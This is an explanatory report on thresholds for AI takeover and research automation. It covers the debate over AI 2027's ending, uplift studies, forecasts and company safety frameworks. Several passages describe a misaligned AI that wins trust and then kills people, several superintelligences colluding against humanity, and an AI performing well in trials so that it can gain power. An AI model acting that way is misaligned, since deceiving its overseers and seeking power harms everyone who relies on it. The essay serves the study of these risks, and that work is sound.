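AI 2027 contains the best-known account of a leader that nobody can stop. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI built by OpenBrain, a fictional company, wins the trust of the company and the US government, then kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in mid-2030. Buterin replied in a July 2025 essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with his own comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

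Buterin accepted most of the scenario for the sake of argument. He objected that it gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. The scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, so the rest of the world should have remarkable technology too. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

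He estimated that, against an airborne disease, cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut it 18-fold, which he thought enough to stop even measles from spreading. The defence wouldn't have to be perfect, because a high chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

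Buterin expects defenders to win in cybersecurity in the long run, because developers could use AI to find the bugs in their software before releasing it. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for critical systems, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario supposes. He also wants people to have their own AI, only slightly weaker than a manipulator's, to help them resist manipulation by analysing what they are told.

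All this holds only if the leading AI does not control every local police force and army, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and has not persuaded people that they needn't defend themselves.

Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare countermeasures quickly enough to foil any particular attack, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. By then the leader might have merged with its competitors or driven them out of business, and he thought a six-month lead was "probably too big" for the defenders to overcome. He would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an AI that was on humanity's side, and he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

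Tom Davidson disagreed about the six months. He thought building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years, so defenders half a year behind would still be in time. The scenario's dates partly support him. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, about 30 months before the attack. If a rival reached the same level six months later and needed 18 months to install defences, it would finish about six months before the attack.

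But Lifland places the point of no return at the end of 2027. The AI spends the following years making sure it can survive without people, and it doesn't hurry because it already controls them. Davidson's argument works if the defenders are racing against the construction of factories and weapons, but not if they are racing against the leader's influence over governments, which could grow within months.

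Kokotajlo also distinguished between surviving a first strike and winning a war. France might protect its power grid against a superintelligent hacker and still have to defeat an army of robots built by the combined industries of the United States and China. He conceded to Buterin that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war than a sudden massacre.

### Would anyone build the defences?

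An AI may be able to design defences that nobody has built. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why, if defensive AI could be relied on to stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis.

Another difficulty arises if the only AI strong enough to design the defences is the one people need protection from. Kokotajlo thought such an AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. As a check, Davidson suggested that human experts list the 50 most promising defences separately from the AI. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, people would have some evidence against it and could retrain it.

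Kokotajlo expected the evidence to be too weak to unite people. He compared the situation to that of OpenAI, whose critics can name reforms that would limit its power but can't agree on whether its failure to adopt them is sinister. Finnveden replied that pressure from the US government and nearly all of civil society would affect OpenAI substantially, while pressure from a few non-profits would have little effect. He thought a company whose staff were united in demanding defences would be in the stronger position. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and only a few worried employees.

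An AI might also win over its rivals. Finnveden thinks several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead and expose the others. People can use courts and laws to make promises they intend to keep, whereas an AI planning a coup asks its partners to trust a proven liar. Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer a large share of the world's future resources, even if the offer would save them. Davidson answered that a few people could make the offer, and that an AI with modest wants might accept much less. Their positions moved closer when Davidson granted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals and that humans might well not be.

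### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A very capable system has little power if people don't connect it to anything important. They argue that an AI would have to prove itself reliable in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions.

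On this view, a threshold that assumes no resistance leaves out most of the obstacles to an AI takeover. Employers, regulators, courts and cautious managers all decide how much power to give an AI, and none of them has to give it as much as it could use.

In his interview, Lifland described how capability turns into power in AI 2027, though he wasn't answering Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenBrain believes its AI is probably trustworthy and finds it so useful that it lets the AI make more and more strategic decisions, perhaps nearly all of them within months. Government officials see how productive the AI makes other people and feel pressure to use it themselves. Countries that hold back fear losing to countries that don't. The AI doesn't need to escape, because it can direct some of the most powerful people in the world from inside the company.

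A trial period in less critical work might not prevent this, since an AI that wanted power would have reason to perform well in the trial. It would work better if it lasted for years and people could detect an AI that was only pretending. The two sides disagree largely about how fast institutions would hand over power and how well they could test an AI first. Competition could speed up the handover, because a company or country with a rival close behind has less time for testing, although several equally good AIs could also check one another.

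### Which thresholds move

Bringing rivals back barely affects thresholds for AI research automation. In the Automated Coder test, suppose the project with AI coders would produce 80 units of progress and the one with human coders 75. If a competitor bought up chips and cut both projects' output by 30%, the projects would produce 56 and 52.5 units, and the AI would still pass. A law against replacing programmers wouldn't change the result either, although it would keep the company from acting on it.

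Rivals and laws can change when such an AI arrives. Competition attracts investment, and a limit on compute would slow research. But two forecasters who disagree about competition and regulation can still agree on whether a given system qualifies. Self-sufficient AI depends on deployment, so it is more sensitive to both. Competitors would speed up automation, while regulators might delay it.

Takeover thresholds can change a lot when rivals and defenders are included, because these are the people the AI has to beat. The figures below are invented, but they show how the same AI could pass or fail Greenblatt's original 25% cut-off if the situation could vary.

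| Situation | Chance of takeover | Above 25%? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has powerful AI | 60% | Yes |
| A rival with trustworthy AI is six months behind, and progress is slow | 5% | No |
| The same rival is six months behind, and progress is very fast | 40% | Yes |
| Rivals are level with the leader, but their AIs join the takeover | 70% | Yes |

To turn a takeover threshold into an estimate of actual risk, a forecaster has to say how far behind the rivals are, how fast AI is improving, and whose side the rivals' AIs would take.

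## How could anyone tell that a threshold has been crossed?

Thresholds for AI research automation depend less on rivals than takeover thresholds do, but they are still hard to check because no company will fire its staff to run the test. AI might reach adequacy, the first stage at which it could make any progress alone, without anyone noticing. As Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence, a barely adequate AI would be much worse at research than the people already doing it, so nobody would hand the work over to it.

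Parity is no easier to observe. In Planned Obsolescence (August 2026), Cotra restated it as the point when the leading company would be better off firing all its technical staff than getting rid of its AI agents. Its managers can only guess whether they have reached that point, because they have never tried to run the company with AI alone.

Evaluators therefore use proxies, which are quantities they can measure now that should change as AI gets closer to the threshold. The most common is uplift, which is how much AI speeds up people's work. Others are the length of the tasks AI can finish and how much customers pay for AI.

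### Taking the AI away

The most careful way to measure uplift is to randomize whether people can use AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first study, which covered February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

A second study began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first study and by 4% for the 47 new ones, or uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% increase in time per task, so neither result rules out a slight slowdown.

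METR thinks the true uplift is higher than it measured because the developers who like AI best stayed out of the study. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

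A study can miss all the uplift by leaving out a single task. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. The whole list takes 92 hours with AI and 110 without, an uplift of 1.2. If the developer leaves out the last task, the study will find no uplift.

This bias grows as AI improves, which makes the experiment less reliable at the time its results matter more. Some developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard for them to record how long any one task took. METR now calls its data "only very weak evidence" about how much uplift has grown.

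### Asking the people who use it

Surveys produce much higher numbers. Anthropic's staff surveys put coding uplift at 1.25, then at 4 seven months later. The surveys it published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, while a poll in spring 2026 had 130.

People are bad at estimating their own uplift. The developers in METR's first study thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. People also tend to estimate how much AI sped up a task rather than how much it helped the project overall. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. But the researcher would never have spent a week on a dashboard, and it may add little to the project.

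METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. METR suspects that even the value estimates are too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier mistakes, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

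A third method uses records of people working with AI. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher collected 5,305 transcripts from seven colleagues and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, which the researcher treats as a soft upper limit on uplift. Epoch AI explains why in a similar analysis: without AI, engineers would have built less or built something else, rather than producing the same work more slowly.

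All these methods compare people who have AI with people who don't. Adequacy and parity are about AI working without people, which none of these methods tests.

### Longer tasks and larger revenues

An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Evaluators usually report the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and time horizons have recently been doubling about every four months.

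Unlike uplift, a time horizon measures AI working alone, but it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that horizons on software tasks that an AI can easily check and that need few new ideas were about 20 times longer than on METR's standard set. The AI can write its own tests for such tasks and keep trying until it passes them, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. He thought horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's set.

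If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress, and a further factor of two or three adds four to six months. Two forecasters could agree completely about the AI and still differ by nearly two years about when it will reach a given horizon, because they had different tasks in mind.

They would also have to decide which horizon is enough. The AI Futures Project isn't sure that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, its milestone for AI that could replace a leading project's coders. Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. An AI that reliably notices and corrects its mistakes could in principle keep going on a task of any length, so each doubling may be easier than the last. The horizon also depends on how reliable the AI has to be. In March 2026 Greenblatt put the horizon for easily checked tasks between a month and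 several years at 50% reliability, but he thought it was much lower at 90%. The 90% horizon is presumably more relevant to a company that has fired its engineers.

Revenue is a useful measure because accountants check it and customers don't pay for test scores. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold in a year, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, as You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number*.

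Both companies were selling some of the best models available, so the difference between threefold and 14-fold growth must come largely from factors other than model quality, such as which products they sold and how much computing power they could spare for customers. Growth can also change quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and expects it to pick up in the fourth, but the slowdown wouldn't mean that its AI had stopped improving. Forecasting an Automated Coder from revenue also requires guessing how much a company would be earning when it first had one.

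### From uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project now gives uplift more weight than time horizons or revenue in forecasting the Automated Coder. It published a simple version of its method in August 2026. The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The wait is then

months = D × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

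where D is the number of months in which the gain doubles.

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

Kokotajlo chose an uplift of 2 as a compromise between METR's experiment and Anthropic's surveys. He also used the surveys to estimate how quickly the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles. Uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The latest Anthropic model in that period was unusually far ahead of the company's trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months because Lifland and Greenblatt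 thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, the trend could still be roughly right even though each number is too high.

The table shows how the answer changes with other inputs.

| Present uplift | Target uplift | Doubling time | Wait for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 20 | 8 months | 34 months |
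| 1.25 | 20 | 5 months | 31 months |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 months |
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 months | 9 months |

Making the target 60% higher adds less than four months to the wait, while making the doubling time 60% longer adds nearly 13, because it lengthens every doubling. Present uplift matters almost as much when it is close to 1. METR's lowest figure implies a wait more than twice as long as Kokotajlo expects, and the surveys imply one less than half as long.

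The target has little effect on the date, but it is the only input related to removing humans. It comes from the group's full model, which gives 32 in the median case. The forecasters lowered the target to allow for AI that can do every coding task but does some less efficiently than people.

High uplift doesn't guarantee this ability. If AI did 95% of a project's coding instantly and none of the rest, uplift would be 20, but the project would still stop without people. The full model avoids this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The group finds it unrealistic that some important tasks would always need people, but an uplift study can't show when AI will be able to do them all.

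### Human-only time

Kokotajlo and Lifland used a different calculation for what happens after AI automates coding. In *Takeoff Forecast*, published alongside AI 2027, they estimated how long each step toward superintelligence would take if humans did the research without AI. They then divided this "human-only" time by how many times faster AI would make progress. For example, a step that would take people five years would take one year if AI made progress five times as fast, or less if the AI improved along the way.

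Splitting the forecast in two lets people say which half they disagree with. One reader might think the step is harder than the forecasters do, and another might doubt that AI will speed up research as much as they predict. But the method needs a human-only baseline, and recent progress can't be used as one because AI now does a meaningful share of the research.

Suppose AI research advanced 12 units last year, and AI had already made it 1.5 times as fast. Without AI, people would have advanced it eight units, so a step of 24 units would take them three years. A forecaster who mistook last year's pace for the human-only pace would estimate two years. If AI then made research five times as fast as people alone, the step would take about seven months, but the forecaster would predict about five, having counted the existing 1.5-fold speed-up twice.

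The AI Futures Project used a similar shortcut in its later model, treating the present rate of progress as what humans would achieve alone. It dropped the shortcut in August 2026 because the assumption was "increasingly false" and made its forecast dates too early. The correction requires an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research. If the speedup is a factor of 1.04, the shortcut hardly matters, but if it is a factor of 2, the shortcut halves the forecast.

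### Current forecasts

Kokotajlo also checks his dates against the AI 2027 scenario. His group estimates that real progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, time horizons and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and his group admits that its members may have leaned unconsciously toward the answers they already believed.

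His colleagues are more cautious. Lifland moves the model's dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He did the same with an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder when he favoured 2030. A third member of the group estimates a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, while the model gave 70% and nearly 90% with that forecaster's own inputs.

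In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for TED-AI, which would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was early 2029 at the latest. In spring 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

Surprises about easier tasks could change all these forecasts. By early March 2026, Cotra already thought her January forecast for time horizons looked too low. By August she thought AI was reaching the specific feats on her list 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She didn't automatically raise her probabilities for the extreme milestones, partly because she had picked feats that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

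### What Anthropic's shares measure

Anthropic has published figures that sound much closer to a removal test. Citing the company's stock-market filing, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August.

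The second figure uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic calculated the figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI had automated.

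The share had risen quickly from below 1% in February. Over 90% of the work had reached at least the level at which AI and people collaborate. But none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, the only level at which the work needs no people.

Even a share of 100% at AL4 would not show that Anthropic could do without its staff. For example, AI might lead all ten stages of a research project, with a 10% chance at each stage of a mistake that would ruin the project unless a person caught it. Every such project would succeed if supervisors caught every such mistake, but only 35% (0.9¹⁰) would succeed without supervisors. Removing the humans would therefore cut output by 65%, far more than the 25% that Cotra's test for full automation allows.

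The code share has the same weakness, and it also leaves out work that isn't code, such as deciding what the code is for and which results to believe. These measures can also understate what the AI can do. If company policy required a person to approve every change, no work would reach AL5 however good the AI was.

Anthropic's measure of judgement bears more directly on what would happen without the researchers. The company took difficult moments from real research sessions and asked Claude to choose the next step. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Research consists largely of such choices, but in this test a person had made all the earlier ones, so Claude never had to continue from its own mistakes.

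The sheer amount of code is another possible guide. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model of production,

research output per person = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the old level

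The answer hardly changes if code is assumed to be a better or worse substitute for the rest of the work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much, and it has freed a lot of time for other work. The answer changes more if AI uses more lines to do the same job. In METR's first study, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. A factor of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the answer from 2.8 to about 2.1. Kwa's own guess is around 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

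By the third quarter, Anthropic's engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The two figures don't use quite the same baseline, but Kwa's formula would now make each researcher 6.7 times as productive. If progress depends on labour as much as Greenblatt estimates, research as a whole would be going about 2.8 times as fast. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not believe in August that AI had even doubled the speed of its research. Much of the new code is probably far less valuable than the old.

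### More direct measures

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects. One comes close to the firing test. Evaluators would give the same research tasks to people working alone, AI working alone, and people and AI working together. This would measure all three quantities in Cotra's definitions, Y(H, 0), Y(0, A) and Y(H, A), without firing anyone.

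Unlike ordinary business, the experiment could detect adequacy, because it gives AI the work before doing so makes commercial sense. Its length would matter, since a two-day trial could pass agents that would get stuck within weeks. But long trials with skilled researchers are expensive, and Chan and colleagues warn that test tasks are usually tidier than real research, where goals are vague and projects depend on one another.

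Several of their other measures use information that companies already have or could collect.

| Measure | What it could detect | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | A move from doing research to directing and checking AI | A change in the company's priorities could look the same |
| Number of researchers | A falling need for people | Each person may become more valuable until AI can do the last human task |
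| Computing power used by the company's own AI agents | Growing reliance on AI for research | More efficient AI needs less computing power for the same work |
| Computing's share of research spending | Chips replacing labour | Larger training runs or dearer chips also raise it |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Willingness to hand over important decisions | Staff may approve everything without looking |
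| Rate of defects in AI's work, with and without human review | How much the reviewers contribute | Some errors take years to find |

The last row of the table gives an idea of what would happen if the reviewers left, which Anthropic's shares do not. Chan and colleagues also mention a broader version of the spending measure that counts labour anywhere in the supply chain, including the people who make the chips and run the power plants. This version would measure how close AI was to the self-sufficiency Cotra describes, not just how close one company was to replacing its researchers.

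Most of these measures lag behind events, and they could change very little at the most important moment. If AI did everything except set the direction of research, most measures would already show a high level of automation, but the few people who set that direction would still limit progress. Automating their work might speed up research dramatically but barely change the measures.

Judging parity requires a different comparison, between losing the AI and losing the technical staff. METR has suggested asking employers how much they would have to be paid to give up AI, and taking AI away from some workers for a month so that people take the question seriously. The same employers could say how much they would have to be paid to give up their technical staff. If a company asked for $5 billion to lose its AI for a year and $20 billion to lose its staff, it would not think it had reached parity.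 These answers would still be opinions, but they would address parity directly and come from people with money at stake.

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) add indicators from a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They consider the size and difficulty of the tasks that staff delegate to AI especially valuable to know. They also recommend tracking the pace of AI progress and researchers' own impressions, which they think are feasible to collect now. Another indicator is the gap between a company's internal and public models, which could reveal that the company was keeping the AI system that is best at research for its own use.

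One of the workshop's indicators concerns whether full automation is near. As AI takes over old tasks, researchers might keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that only people can do. If so, the share of today's tasks that AI can perform would approach 100% while the researchers were still needed. An evaluator could watch for this by updating the list of tasks every few months and checking whether the new tasks still included some that only people could do.

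The workshop's participants doubted that better data would settle their dispute in advance. Those who expected rapid automation could treat each remaining weakness as a temporary problem with the software around the AI, while those who expected a plateau could reply that AI had automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and would get stuck on the rest. Both explanations fit an AI that writes nearly all of a company's code but still needs people to tell it what to write.

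## Where do company rules and laws use counterfactual thresholds?

AI companies have published plans that depend on whether their own models have crossed such thresholds, so they have to judge this even when the evidence is poor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each list levels of dangerous capability and the precautions that go with them. All three have thresholds for AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research.

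| Framework | Threshold | Compared with | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026), first test | AI could "fully substitute" for all the company's research scientists and engineers | Present staff, within a factor of five of their cost | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports with outside review |
| Anthropic, second test | AI capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automation | Progress without significant help from AI | The same |
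| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | No release until safeguards are good enough |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | Safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
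| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025), acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates of progress | Tighter security and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | The team, at about the same total cost | The same, with stronger security |

Anthropic's first test resembles Cotra's firing test. Cotra allows progress to slow by up to 25% after the researchers leave, while Anthropic is stricter and requires AI that could replace them completely. Anthropic's test is more lenient about cost, since the AI may cost up to five times as much as the researchers. Greenblatt allowed the same factor of five in his revised definition of TEDAI.

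A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as a human engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. To apply this definition, someone has to estimate how much more the researchers would have achieved that year with those assistants, and then judge whether the model helps as much.

AI reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two criteria. The first is being a superhuman research agent, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing such an agent from AI that already beats people at narrow tasks. The second is producing an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. A company whose AI had tripled its rate of progress would be past Anthropic's twofold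 threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold one.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Google DeepMind's main worry is the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Google DeepMind's response concentrates on security because someone who stole a model that could do AI research could use it to build better ones.

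Anthropic's thresholds once came with a commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 because of what it called a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others went ahead. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

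### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic has reworded its research threshold several times since the start of 2025. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration in progress. The February 2026 version described the acceleration as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

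Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and others the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the second. The two can differ a lot when computing power is scarce.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of gains in one, and those gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, companies use three times as much computing power in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. To double that rate, a company would have to make a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year, not 18-fold.

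The July 2026 revision dealt with a harder problem, which is that AI can speed up progress compared with what people would achieve without it, even if progress is no faster than before. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 units a year. The easy discoveries then run out, so people working alone would manage only 4 units a year, but with AI they still achieve 10. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI.

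Anthropic decided that this should not count. It argued that if other factors kept slowing progress as fast as AI sped it up, the trend might just continue. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". The current test is, in effect,

R ≥ 2 × the larger of R₀ and R₁

R is the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects. R₀ is the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and R₁ is the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. In the example, R₀ is 4 and R₁ is 10, so R would have to reach 20. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

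Because R₁ is something people have observed, including it makes the test depend less on imagining a company without AI. However, a company could come to rely on AI for most of its progress without meeting this test. If the AI were untrustworthy, that reliance would be dangerous even if progress were no faster than before. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that it relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage its work, which should cover at least part of this risk.

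### Anthropic's verdicts

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold at the time, which was full automation of entry-level research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its wider claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

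Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models in use on July 15, including an internal model called "Model 2". The company did not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, describes CoBench, a test Anthropic used to see whether AI could replace its researchers. The AI has to find the underlying causes of real problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

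These scores probably understate how close the models are to replacing staff, because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. If the removed problems had made up half of the original set, and Model 2 could solve them all, it would have diagnosed about 81% of the full set. But finding the cause of a known problem is only one part of a researcher's job.

For the second test, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant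 researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty. METR later estimated that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

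Even an exact doubling might not be enough, depending on how one reads the test. Suppose AI accounts for 60% of the rise from a pace of 1 to a pace of 2, and extra staff and chips account for the rest. Without AI, the pace would now be 1.4. If R₀ is 1.4, the threshold is 2.8, and a pace of 2 is well short of it. But Anthropic also says that the doubling need only be "substantially attributable" to automation, which suggests that extra staff and chips may supply part of it. On that looser reading, the baseline is the old pace of 1, and the threshold is 2.

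Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning. It worries most about a gain of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ times within a year. If the normal gain is 9 times a year, as in its example, that would be between 3 and 10 times the normal pace.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". The card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, made a similar assessment but called it uncertain. METR (2026), which had tested an early version, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

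A day later, Anthropic told the US stock-market regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true, since the system card assessed one model while the filing concerned the company's overall progress. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because the test covers a doubling that Anthropic would "observe or expect".

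It makes sense to allow expectations, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they can a measurement. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers.

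It isn't clear what the decision requires Anthropic to do. Some of its commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross this threshold, and it has not said that any existing model does. The company had completed at least one of the planned measures before the decision. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, which it had compared with the results of its public bug bounties. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

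### How sure does a company have to be?

OpenAI judged in August 2025 that GPT-5 was below its High level for self-improvement, and Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below both of its research levels. Outsiders have been less involved in these judgments at OpenAI than at Anthropic. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that the GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for biology, cyberattack and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement.

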